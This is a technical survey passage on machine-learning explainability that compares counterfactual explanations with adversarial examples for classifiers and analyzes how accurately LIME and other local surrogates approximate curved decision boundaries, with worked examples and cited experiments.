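Mothilal and colleagues get feature weights from counterfactuals by generating several for the same input and counting how often each feature changes. A feature that changes in three out of four has a weight of 0.75. When DiCE generated the counterfactuals for the German data, the correlation between these weights and those from LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The two features that DiCE changed most often were 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. Part of the difference comes from DiCE's reward for variety,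 which leads it to change features that a search for the closest counterfactual would leave unchanged. Agreement was better with Wachter and colleagues' method, which has no such reward.

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley values and counterfactual frequencies give features the same weights if the counterfactuals meet certain requirements, whatever method generates them. One way to link the two is to use the counterfactuals as SHAP's baseline, so that the Shapley values measure what separates the input from inputs with a different outcome.

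In practice, the disagreements can be large. Mothilal and colleagues examined a model that uses more than 200 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to the hospital. DiCE ranked triage measurements highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. Changing LIME's third most important feature produced more valid counterfactuals than changing its first.

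## Whether a nearest boundary point is an explanation or an adversarial example

ABLE, from the previous section, finds the boundary with adversarial attacks, which researchers originally developed to make classifiers fail. This works because an attack and a counterfactual search can be the same calculation.

People react differently to the results. A refused applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough has a reason for the refusal, but most people would call it a malfunction if an invisible change to a photograph made a classifier label a ship "plane". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this contrast the "explanatory divide". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models.

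### One optimization problem

Browne and Swift write both searches as

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d is a distance and y′ is a class other than the one the model gives x. Nothing in this formula indicates whether x is a loan application or a photograph, or whether y′ is the right answer for x′.

DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 change that reverses the sign of a two-class score. For a linear score, it takes the step −f(x)w/‖w‖², which is the shortest route to the boundary in the loan example. For a curved score, it replaces w with the gradient at the current point and repeats the step until the class changes. On the curved loan model f(x) = 0.8x1 + 3x2² − 1, the first step lands on (0.685, 0.477), the same point that the local surrogate gave. The search stops there because the point is past the boundary. This point is 0.333 from the start, whereas the nearest boundary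 point is 0.236 away.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2017, minimizes

c × ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

and keeps every feature between 0 and 1. The penalty ℓ is positive until the model's class changes, and c sets how heavily it counts against the distance. For an applicant with a negative score, one version of ℓ is max(0, −2f(x′)), which falls steadily as the score rises and is zero from the boundary onward. Wachter and colleagues' formula has the same structure, but it penalizes the *squared* gap between the score and its target.

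Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out how closely these methods agree when the score is linear, with weights w. They write the counterfactual search as minimizing

(f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²,

where s is the target score. In this version λ multiplies the distance instead of the score term, so it has to *shrink* for the search to reach its target. (The paper says that λ increases, which is right only for the original formula.)

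Let m = s − f(x) be the gap to the target. The best change is parallel to w, so we can write it as tw, and the quantity to minimize becomes (t‖w‖² − m)² + λt²‖w‖². Its derivative with respect to t is zero when t(λ + ‖w‖²) = m. The change is therefore

m w/(λ + ‖w‖²).

If the target is the boundary, then s = 0 and m = −f(x). The step then differs from DeepFool's only in the λ in the denominator, so the two converge as λ goes to 0. In the loan example, m is 0.48 and ‖w‖² is 1, so setting λ = 1/99 moves the applicant 99% of the way to the boundary, as λ = 99 did in the original formula.

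Pawelczyk and colleagues say the methods agree exactly at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). This doesn't follow from their lemma, because they drop a factor of 1/λ in the appendix. In the loan example, where ‖w‖² = 1, the formula divides by zero. For ‖w‖² = 2 it gives λ = 2, which stops the search halfway to the boundary. The equivalence is still correct as a limit.

Carlini and Wagner's attack doesn't need a limit. Its best change is cw until that reaches the boundary, after which increasing c has no effect. In the loan example, any c of at least 0.48 gives DeepFool's answer, (0.884, 0.488).

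However, the methods agree only if they use the same distance. With the scaled L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the counterfactual in the loan example changes one feature, while DeepFool changes both.

### How similar the results are on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper limits on the distance between a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The limits held in their experiments, but this is weak evidence that the two are similar, because the limits can be extremely loose. In the loan example with λ = 1/99, the counterfactual and DeepFool's answer are 0.0048 apart, while the limit is about 47. As λ shrinks, the two answers converge but the limit grows.

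Their direct comparisons are more informative. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three datasets: Adult income (48,842 people), COMPAS, which covers defendants released on bail (10,000 people), and German credit (1,000 applications). They compared the methods' changes to the same input using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the feature changes from two methods rank in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

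Two of the methods compared, C-CHVAE and NAE (natural adversarial examples), search with a generative model, a network that turns short codes into realistic data. C-CHVAE searches for counterfactuals and NAE for adversarial examples. The table gives the average correlations for the neural networks on two of the datasets.

| Data | Counterfactual method | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
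| Adult | Wachter and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Adult | C-CHVAE | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS | Wachter and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS | C-CHVAE | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

How a method searches matters more than whether its inventors meant it to explain or to deceive. The correlations were between about 0.9 and 1.0 when both methods followed gradients or both used a generative model, and usually much lower otherwise. On the German data, the correlation between C-CHVAE and the gradient-based attacks fell as low as 0.52.

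The experimental design explains part of this. All the methods used L2 distance, although Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance. C-CHVAE and NAE used the same generative model, and their objectives are identical when every feature is free to change. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes.

The experiments didn't test whether any of the new classifications were wrong. An altered applicant doesn't exist, so there is no record of whether she repaid her loan. "Adversarial example" here means only that an attack algorithm produced the point.

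### What might separate them

Wachter and colleagues call DeepFool's result "a counterfactual by a different name", but they say that in practice most attacks make tiny changes to many features, whereas a readable explanation changes only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't describe a possible world. They conclude that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original input, and that counterfactuals for images need more research before anyone can rely on them.

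Browne and Swift reject both differences. They cite an attack by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel, which is usually enough to produce at least one wrong label. This change is as short as possible and people can see it, yet it explains nothing. They also note that classifiers still mislabel some altered images after someone prints and photographs them, so these images can exist in the real world. This second reply is less convincing, because they concede that such patterns are unlikely to arise by chance, and an applicant needs a goal that is realistic as well as possible.

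Browne and Swift think explanations differ from adversarial examples in what their features mean. Income and age mean something to the person who receives the explanation. Even a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race is an explanation, although it may only show that nobody should accept the decision. But the redness of one pixel is no reason to label an image "building". Browne and Swift suggest stating counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal units. If one unit responded to hubcaps, for example, the explanation could be that raising its activation from 0.32 to 0.87 would change the label from "building" to "car". In 2020, they considered units with such clear meanings to be exceptions. One unit that researchers had examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

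This explains why people can't make sense of a change to individual pixels, but it doesn't distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. The number of pets on a loan application is as easy to understand as income, yet inventing two pets to get the loan would still be a trick. Freiesleben adds that researchers have made adversarial examples for tabular data by asking experts which features are irrelevant, while others have made sensible counterfactual images without using higher-level concepts.

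Freiesleben instead defines the two by their relation to the truth and to the original input:

- An *alternative* to x is any input that the model puts in a different class from x.
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An *adversarial* is an alternative within some chosen distance ε of x that the model *misclassifies*, meaning that the model's class differs from the input's true label.

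To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ, he imagines a perfect classifier, which is right about every image that has a true label. We can still look for the image nearest to a handwritten 3 that belongs to another class, and might find a 9 that resembles the 3. That 9 is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never mislabels an image.

The same reasoning applies to imperfect models. Suppose people who earn at least £40,000 repay their loans and people who earn less don't, and a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000. If the bank's threshold is £36,000, the nearest counterfactual is someone who gets the loan and doesn't repay it, so it is also adversarial if ε is large enough. If the threshold is £45,000, the nearest counterfactual is someone who does repay, so it isn't adversarial, even though the bank wrongly refuses everyone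 who earns between £40,000 and £45,000. The search is the same in both cases, but whether its result is adversarial depends on the true boundary, which isn't part of the optimization problem.

For images, the nearest boundary point is usually adversarial. Pictures of different things are far apart in pixel space, and most of the space between them contains no training data. The model's boundary often passes much closer to a picture than the point where a person would change the label.

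The requirement that a counterfactual be the *closest* alternative also has a purpose. Suppose two altered applicants would both get a loan, and the only difference between them is that the more distant one also has a different gender. If the bank reported that one, the applicant would think her gender mattered when it made no difference. An adversarial example doesn't have to be the closest, because one slightly farther away still fools the model. Under these definitions, neither group contains the other. (A continuous model has no closest input in another class, as the loan example showed, so the definition of a counterfactual works only if we take the boundary point itself.)

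Freiesleben's distinction is the most precise of the three, but it is hard to apply because it depends on true labels, which he acknowledges are often expensive or unknown. They are especially hard to find where people most want counterfactuals. Browne and Swift point out that when an institution uses a model to decide loans or parole, there is no independent truth to compare the decision with. Some inputs, such as a meaningless smear of pixels, have no true label. The model can't misclassify such an input, so the input can be a proper counterfactual under these definitions. Even a perfect classifier could therefore have useless counterfactuals.

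He suggests replacing true labels with causal knowledge. A change would count as adversarial if it altered the decision through features that don't causally affect the outcome. Even without knowing whether the applicant would repay, we can see that two invented pets shouldn't help her. This approach is promising for tabular data, where even partial causal knowledge may be enough, but he doubts that it would work for individual pixels.

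*Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) distinguishes the two by purpose, saying that people create adversarial examples to harm a model and counterfactuals to understand it. But the same point can serve both purposes, so purpose can't settle which of the two a given point is. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an altered input as adversarial if no feature has changed by more than a set amount. That is convenient for an algorithm, but it would also classify the counterfactual for an applicant £100 short of a reasonable threshold as adversarial.

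A boundary point can therefore be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, and it still gives true information about the model. If adding an invisible pattern to an image changes the prediction from "ship" to "plane", the model depends on that pattern. Freiesleben doubts that a better distance measure would remove such cases, because the altered image looks almost identical to the original and would be close to it under any sensible measure. He thinks the model is partly at fault because it hasn't learned the concepts people use. A developer would want to know about this flaw, although an applicant couldn't act on it.

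### Measuring robustness by distance

The distance to the nearest boundary point also measures robustness, since it is the size of the smallest change that can alter the model's answer. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* compares this measure with a common type of attack that minimizes the network's loss for the wrong class within a set distance of the input. The loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the wrong class, so minimizing it can move the input past the boundary.

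The test used a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes, with each image reduced to 200 numbers. For one ship and an L2 budget of 0.5, the attack produced an input 0.494 away that the network classified as a plane, while the closest flip point was 0.178 away. The two directions differed by 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat, a straight line in the attack's direction would cross it after 0.178/cos(12.7°), or about 0.182, so nearly all of the extra distance would come from continuing past the boundary rather than from moving in the wrong direction.

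A second image was 2.14 from its closest flip point. An attack with a budget of 0.5 fails on this image, and the failure doesn't show whether the boundary is just outside the budget or four times as far away.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries* concludes that the attack underestimates how vulnerable the model is. That is true if someone reads 0.494 as the distance to the boundary. But researchers often use a budget only to test whether *any* change within it can fool the model, and for the first image both methods find such a change. Finding the flip point takes a similar amount of computation and also shows how far inside the budget the weakness lies. It can't prove that an image is safe, though, because the search may miss a closer boundary point.

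### Requiring realistic counterfactuals

If adversarial examples are a problem because they are unrealistic, one remedy is to reject unrealistic counterfactuals. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) lists connectedness to real data as a requirement, along with closeness and stability. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) define connectedness in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, where a counterfactual is *justified* if a continuous path links it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where no training example supports the model's prediction.

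A black-box method can't examine every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues use chains of points, each less than ε from the next and all in the same class. They test the area around an input as follows:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in a different class, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points in the ball and keep those that the model puts in the example's class.
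3. Link points that are less than ε apart, and check which groups connect to the training example.
4. For the other groups, search farther out, one training example at a time, until they connect to one or stop growing.

In an illustration with two interlocking crescents of points, a random forest of three trees classified 98% of the held-out data correctly. But near one input, it predicted the other class in a small square region that contained no training examples, so a search for the nearest counterfactual could end there. Laugel and colleagues report that this risk is high on several datasets and that most existing methods don't distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones.

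The test requires training data, which an outsider doesn't have, and dense samples, which are practical only with few features. Passing it may also mean little for images. *Investigating Decision Boundaries* reports that, in the ship and plane network, paths that never left the "ship" class connected every pair of correctly classified test ships. If the "plane" class is connected in the same way, a ship image altered just enough to cross the boundary may well have a path to a real plane. It would then count as justified even though it still looks like a ship.

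A second approach is to search with a generative model. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, note that ordinary gradient searches on images tend to produce adversarial examples. Their method changes the generative model's short code for an image instead of the pixels, then decodes the new code into an image. The new image stays close to the data manifold, the region where realistic images lie. They demonstrate the method on handwritten digits and photographs of faces.

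Their title calls this an adversarial attack with good reason, since Pawelczyk and colleagues showed with C-CHVAE and NAE that searching the latent space of a generative model produces both realistic counterfactuals and realistic adversarial examples. The result also depends on the quality of the generative model, and the smallest change to the latent code is not necessarily the smallest change to the image.

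Other recent methods also borrow openly from adversarial attacks. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses causal knowledge to guide an adversarial search for counterfactual images. *ATEX-CF* (2026) explains neural networks that classify items, such as people in a social network, by their links to other items. It combines deleting existing links with adding new ones, using attack techniques to find additions that would strongly affect the prediction.

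Realistic counterfactuals have to be at least as far from the input as unconstrained ones, as the earlier isolation forest tests showed. A deeper objection is that they may describe the data more than the model. Suppose two classifiers both recognize planes by their shape, but the second also labels an image "plane" whenever it contains a faint noise pattern. Given an image of a ship, a generative model that produces only clean images could give both classifiers the same counterfactual, a ship with wings. An unconstrained search would find the noise pattern and expose the second classifier's flaw. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that, in practice, a model can have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones.

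The realistic counterfactual is true, because both classifiers would call the winged image a plane. It is also better for giving advice. But someone checking a model for faults should look at the unconstrained boundary point first.

One reply to the objection is to judge realism by what the model itself has learned. ECCCo, a 2024 method, penalizes counterfactuals that don't fit the model's learned picture of the desired class. According to Altmeyer and colleagues, its counterfactuals are plausible only if that picture is plausible. An implausible result then points to a fault in the model.

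### Changing the model instead

If a model's nearest boundary points are nonsense, its developer can try to move the boundary through adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs to the training data with their original labels. Once small meaningless changes no longer reach the boundary, a counterfactual has to change something more substantial. Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier work which found that counterfactuals were more meaningful for robust classifiers, and that good ones were almost trivial to generate when several adversarially trained networks were combined by voting.

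Their own method, counterfactual training, uses the counterfactual search itself during training:

1. Pick some training inputs and a different target class for each, and run a gradient-based counterfactual search.
2. If a search reaches the target class, compare its result with a real example of that class. Adjust the network to raise the real example's score and lower the counterfactual's.
3. From the early steps of each search, keep a point at which no feature has changed by more than a small amount. Train the network to give this point the original label.
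4. If a feature can't change in reality, such as age, don't penalize the counterfactual for being unrealistic in that feature.

As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two adjustments in step 2 increasingly cancel out. Step 3 provides adversarial training with almost no extra computation, because the search has already produced the altered inputs. Step 4 tends to make the network rely less on features that people can't change.

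Altmeyer and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets. The table shows the five that aren't synthetic. "Implausibility" is the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class. "Cost" is the size of the change when some features must stay fixed. "Validity" is the share of searches that reached the target class with all features free to change.

| | Implausibility | Cost | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
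|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | no clear change | no clear change | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 11% lower | 44% lower | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% lower | 18% higher | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% lower | 66% lower | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% lower | 35% higher | 100% | 100% |

The gains in plausibility on these datasets are modest, though they were larger on some of the synthetic data, up to 59% for points arranged in concentric circles. A second measure, which compares the counterfactuals with real data as a group, improved by 25% to 63% on the four tabular datasets but gave no clear result for digits. Both measures are based on closeness to real examples, which the training aims for, so they don't show that people would find the counterfactuals more believable.

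The improvement in robustness is clearer. When Altmeyer and colleagues attacked the models with changes of up to 0.1 per feature, the accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while networks given counterfactual training remained much more accurate. Counterfactual training mostly did not affect accuracy on unaltered data, but it lowered accuracy substantially on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network's higher score there came partly from meaningless patterns in the data.

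The greater distance to counterfactuals for digits is partly a sign of success, because counterfactual training removed the small adversarial changes that worked on the ordinary network. The lower validity is harder to excuse, because more than a quarter of the searches on the credit card data found no counterfactual, and those clients would get no explanation. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more counterfactuals.

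Training also takes longer with this method, but using it only for the second half still helped. This suggests a developer could use it to adjust an existing model. It can't help an outside auditor, because the auditor has to explain the model the bank already uses.

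## How accurate a straight-line approximation is

A linear surrogate assumes that the model behaves like a straight line wherever the samples fall. One feature is enough to show how this can fail. Take the score

f(x) = x³ − 0.25x

and explain it at x = 0 with three samples, at −h, 0 and h. The least-squares slope is the sum of x × f(x) divided by the sum of x², which gives

2h(h³ − 0.25h)/(2h²) = h² − 0.25.

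With h = 0.1 the slope is −0.24, so raising x appears to lower the score. With h = 0.5 the slope is exactly zero, so x seems irrelevant. With h = 1 the slope is +0.75, so raising x appears to increase the score a lot.

The gradient at 0 is −0.25 for every h. It describes an infinitely small step, and the surrogate's slope approaches it as h shrinks. For larger h, the surrogate's slope describes the overall trend between −h and h, which can have the opposite sign from the gradient.

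All three samples lie exactly on the fitted line for every h, so the fitting error is zero even when the slope's sign flips. More samples would reveal the bend, but they would also shift the value of h at which the sign changes. If we spread them evenly between −h and h, the slope becomes 0.6h² − 0.25, which changes sign at about h = 0.65.

The gradient is not always a better guide than the surrogate. Suppose the model approves anyone with a score of at least 0.1. Following the gradient means lowering x, which raises the score to at most 0.048 before it falls. The nearest boundary point is in the other direction, at about x = 0.638. The surrogate with h = 1 gives the right direction, but it places the boundary at x = 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.13, where the true score is −0.03.

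### What LIME recovers from a linear model

A straight-line approximation can't reproduce a curve, so explaining a linear model is a fairer test. LIME for tabular data doesn't fully pass this test, because it replaces each numerical feature with a binary indicator of whether the value falls in the same bin as the input's value.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg calculate what LIME returns when the black box is f(x) = a1x1 + a2x2 + ... + b. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

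- The samples come from a bell curve with the same standard deviation in every feature.
- The bins are the quantiles of that bell curve.
- A sample at distance D from the input has weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width and D is the ordinary L2 distance.
- The final step is a weighted least-squares regression with no penalty and no selection of features.

With enough samples, the coefficient of feature j settles at a fixed value. The paper gives a long formula for it, which simplifies to

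aj × (average of xj inside the input's bin − average of xj outside it),

where both averages use the kernel's weights. The random error around this value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

This result is partly favorable to LIME. For a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative aj, the rate at which the output changes with feature j. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

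When the model is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient, but the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2 with eight irrelevant features and 10,000 samples. LIME correctly gave the irrelevant features coefficients near zero, but it gave x1 about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1, although the model's coefficients for them are equal in size. LIME can therefore rank features wrongly even when the model is linear. They advise against reading too much into the sizes of the coefficients.

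### Kernel widths that erase a feature

The constant can also be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width in the same test from 1 to 0.53, x2 disappeared from the explanation but x1 kept a nonzero coefficient.

Their formula shows how this happens. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its quartile bins meet at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The applicant's value is 0.5, which puts her in the third bin.

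| Kernel width | LIME's coefficient, as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| Very wide | 0.43 |

With a kernel width of 0.5, most of the weight is on samples close to 0.5, near the top of her bin, so many of the samples just outside the bin are above it. The outside average (0.46) is then higher than the inside average (0.35), and the coefficient gets the wrong sign. With a wide kernel, samples from the two lower bins count for more and pull the outside average down. At some width in between, the two averages are equal and the feature's coefficient is zero, however large its true effect is.

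The surrogate is also inaccurate at the input it explains. Under the same assumptions, as the number of samples grows, its output there approaches the model's output at the *average* sample in the input's bins. With a width of 1, that average is 0.33 in this example, so LIME in effect evaluates the model at 0.33 instead of the applicant's 0.5. More samples don't remove this error. It disappears only if the input is at the average or if the errors from different features cancel.

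These results are for a modified version of LIME. The LIME package itself measures distance by counting the features whose bins differ. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg) analyzes the default weights and extends the theory to any model with bounded outputs. With these weights, the kernel width doesn't affect the explanation of a linear model, so changing it can't remove a feature from the explanation, although changing the number of bins can.

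Suppose the training data are spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input just above zero is in the third bin, so its coefficient is the true one multiplied by 3.3, which is 2.5 minus the mean of the other three bin averages (about −0.8). With five bins, the same input is in the middle bin, whose average is 0, and the other four averages also have a mean of 0, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten features, and changing four bins to five reduced every coefficient to almost zero.

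For nonlinear models, the coefficients again depend on the kernel width. As the kernel widens, each coefficient approaches the average output in the input's bin minus the average in the other bins, and as it narrows, every coefficient approaches zero. Between these limits, a coefficient can change sign, as in the cubic example. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this happen to one feature's coefficient on a real wine dataset as they widened the kernel.

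They recommend wide kernels for this reason and consider the default satisfactory. This is sensible for avoiding arbitrary signs, but it makes the surrogate much less local than intended. Whatever the width, every input in the same combination of bins gets the same surrogate, so the surrogate can't match a model whose output varies within that combination.

Counting bins can also make distant behavior look local. Suppose a model has two features with four bins each and outputs 1 in one of the 16 cells and 0 elsewhere. For an input inside that cell, a very wide kernel gives both features a coefficient of 1/4. For an input in the same bin for the first feature but far away in the second, the first feature's coefficient is still 1/4, even though the model is flat around that input. Garreau and von Luxburg show that real decision trees produce the same artifact, though they expect it to be less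 visible with many features because such alignments are rarer.

### The right direction but the wrong distance

Most of these faults come from LIME's bins and weights. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* tests a separate question, whether neural networks are close enough to linear for *any* straight-line approximation to work. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used the 12-layer ship and plane network described earlier, which classified 84% of the test images correctly. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs.

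They first tested a common shortcut that estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two class scores by the length of the gap's gradient. This is the distance formula from the linear loan example, with the gradient in place of the weights. The estimate was too short by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of up to 20 or more for more distant images.

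They then kept the gradient's direction but discarded the estimated distance, and searched along it until the class changed. The point where it changed was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point, but in 7% of cases the search left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

These findings are compatible because a gradient has a direction and a length, and one can be right when the other is wrong. Suppose a model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1, and an applicant at distance r from the center has the score (r − 1)³. At r = 0.5 the score is −0.125. The gradient points straight outward, which is the shortest way to the boundary. Its length is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the estimated distance is 0.125/0.75 = 0.17, a third of the true 0.5. The estimate is too short because the score rises quickly at first and then levels off near the boundary. An estimate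 20 times too short means the gap between the scores closes, on average, about 20 times more slowly on the way to the boundary than at the start.

The distance result supports searching for the boundary, so an explanation that tells an applicant how far she has to go should find the actual crossing instead of calculating it from a linear formula. The local slope is still usually a good guide to which way the boundary lies, which supports the use of surrogates. This direction result also suggests a compromise that needs little computation, in which one follows the gradient and locates the crossing by bisection.

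The ratio of 1.06 makes the direction look more accurate than it is. If the boundary were flat, a line 19 degrees off the shortest route would still reach it at 1.06 times the distance. But the sideways part of that step would be a third of its length and would consist of changes that don't affect the decision. This matters little for measuring robustness, but it matters more if someone uses the direction to tell which features count. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also found that the angle between the gradient and the shortest route tended to grow with distance from the boundary, so the gradients tended to be least reliable for the images farthest from it.

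Yousefzadeh and O'Leary present their results as evidence against LIME, but they tested gradients and didn't fit any LIME surrogates. A surrogate fitted to samples from both sides of the boundary uses information that the gradient at the image doesn't contain. A surrogate centered on the boundary, as in Laugel and colleagues' method, uses even more.

### How much boundaries bend

Part of their argument also confuses a nonlinear score with a curved boundary. They plot the network's output along lines from images to flip points and conclude that the boundary is far from flat. But the output can bend along such a line even when the boundary is flat. For example, the score (0.8x1 + 0.6x2 − 1)³ is strongly nonlinear, but its boundary is the same straight line as in the loan example.

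Two of their other tests are better evidence that the boundary is not flat. Along lines connecting pairs of flip points, the output departed from the 50% that a flat boundary would give. Also, 11% of the straight lines between correctly classified test ships passed through "plane", which could not happen if a flat boundary separated ships from planes.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found something similar for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If all the scores were linear, any blend of images from one class would stay in that class. Blends of two images stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually didn't.

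These tests compare images that may be far apart, so they show only that boundaries bend somewhere. For a local surrogate, we need to know how much the boundary bends near one input. Curvature measures this. In a given direction along the boundary, it is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best matches the bend, so a flat boundary has a curvature of 0.

In the curved loan model, the boundary's curvature at the point nearest the applicant is 0.20, which corresponds to a circle of radius 5. She is only 0.236 from that point, so the boundary is almost flat over that distance. But the gradient at her position is 16 degrees off the shortest route to the boundary, because the slope of the score changes along the way. A nearly flat boundary therefore helps a surrogate centered on the boundary, but doesn't guarantee that one fitted around the applicant will approximate it well.

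Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and curved noticeably in only a few. These directions were largely the same across images.

But the curved directions matter most, which makes this result less reassuring for linear surrogates. Fawzi and colleagues identified the 200 most strongly curved directions that the images shared, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The networks were much more sensitive to noise in these directions than in the others. The part of a typical adversarial change that lay within these 200 directions had 60% to 64% of the change's total length, compared with 25% for random noise.

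In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found an image pattern, a faint diamond striping, that made a network label almost any picture "frog". Subtracting the pattern had the same effect as adding it, because the class score rose roughly symmetrically in both directions. For an image near the middle of such a curve, the samples on the two sides cancel out, and a linear surrogate gives the pattern a weight near zero. The pattern would seem irrelevant even though adding or subtracting it can change the class.

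Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurements so far in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point. They then repeated the search, each time in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions.

If the boundaries between an image's own class and the other nine were all flat, this search could find at most nine directions, leaving aside the limits on pixel values. Each would be a combination of the nine directions that lead straight to those boundaries, so any direction left after that would run parallel to all the boundaries and never reach one. Paiton and colleagues found all 50 directions for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one to the next. A change of length 0.5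 along any of the first ten was enough to make an ordinarily trained network misclassify every image. These boundaries are therefore almost certainly not flat on the scale that matters for explanations. The result is also a problem for nearest-boundary counterfactuals, because the nearest boundary point is only slightly closer than many others that involve completely different changes.

At every boundary point Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary bent toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. As in the earlier work, it curved more in adversarial directions than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and moved them farther away, and the training method affected curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did. A linear surrogate should therefore be more accurate for an adversarially trained network, although Paiton and colleagues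 didn't fit any surrogates.

A straight-line approximation may be less accurate for deeper networks. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) calculates that, in networks with random weights, some of the boundary's curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers. Trained networks may not behave this way. Fawzi and colleagues found mostly flat boundaries in them, which suggests that training keeps curvature low in most directions.

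### Networks made of flat pieces

A ReLU network is linear for each pattern of on and off units, so its boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases. Jetley and colleagues note that the curvature of such a boundary is zero on the flat pieces and undefined on the creases.

These networks can closely approximate a curved function with many linear pieces, so a linear surrogate is not always exact for them. A surrogate that works directly on the features is exact if all its samples fall within one linear piece. It then recovers the gradient of that piece but gives no information about the next one. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so in a deep network the piece around an input may be far too small to contain the boundary. If the samples cover several pieces, the surrogate's slope is again an average that depends on the kernel width.

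Standard curvature formulas miss this bending because they rely on second derivatives, which are zero inside each linear piece. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured curvature on networks with smooth units and left ReLU networks, which were about as accurate, to future work.

### Surrogates that can bend

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) tries to address these problems with HF-LIME (high-fidelity LIME), which still uses a local surrogate, but not a straight-line one.

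HF-LIME first changes the sampling. It draws a random direction and then a random distance, with short distances more likely, so the samples are already concentrated where the kernel would put the weight, instead of being spread widely and then reweighted. Shrestha and colleagues take this step from LEMON, an earlier method that still fits a linear formula.

The second change is to the formula. HF-LIME uses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which add up *hinge functions* such as max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x). Each hinge is flat on one side of the point t and sloped on the other, so the formula can change slope at t. For the cubic at the start of this section, hinges at −0.3 and 0.3 could show a score that falls in the middle and rises on either side. The formula can also multiply hinges together to represent interactions between features.

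Shrestha and colleagues compared the three methods on five datasets, with three types of classifier and six kernel widths. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the model's. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for most of the improvement and the bends for the rest. The test points came from the kind of neighborhood that HF-LIME and LEMON train on, which puts LIME at a disadvantage and makes the comparison between HF-LIME and LEMON the fairer one.

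The table gives the errors for a neural network trained on diabetes data with nine features.

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON (linear) | HF-LIME (hinges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
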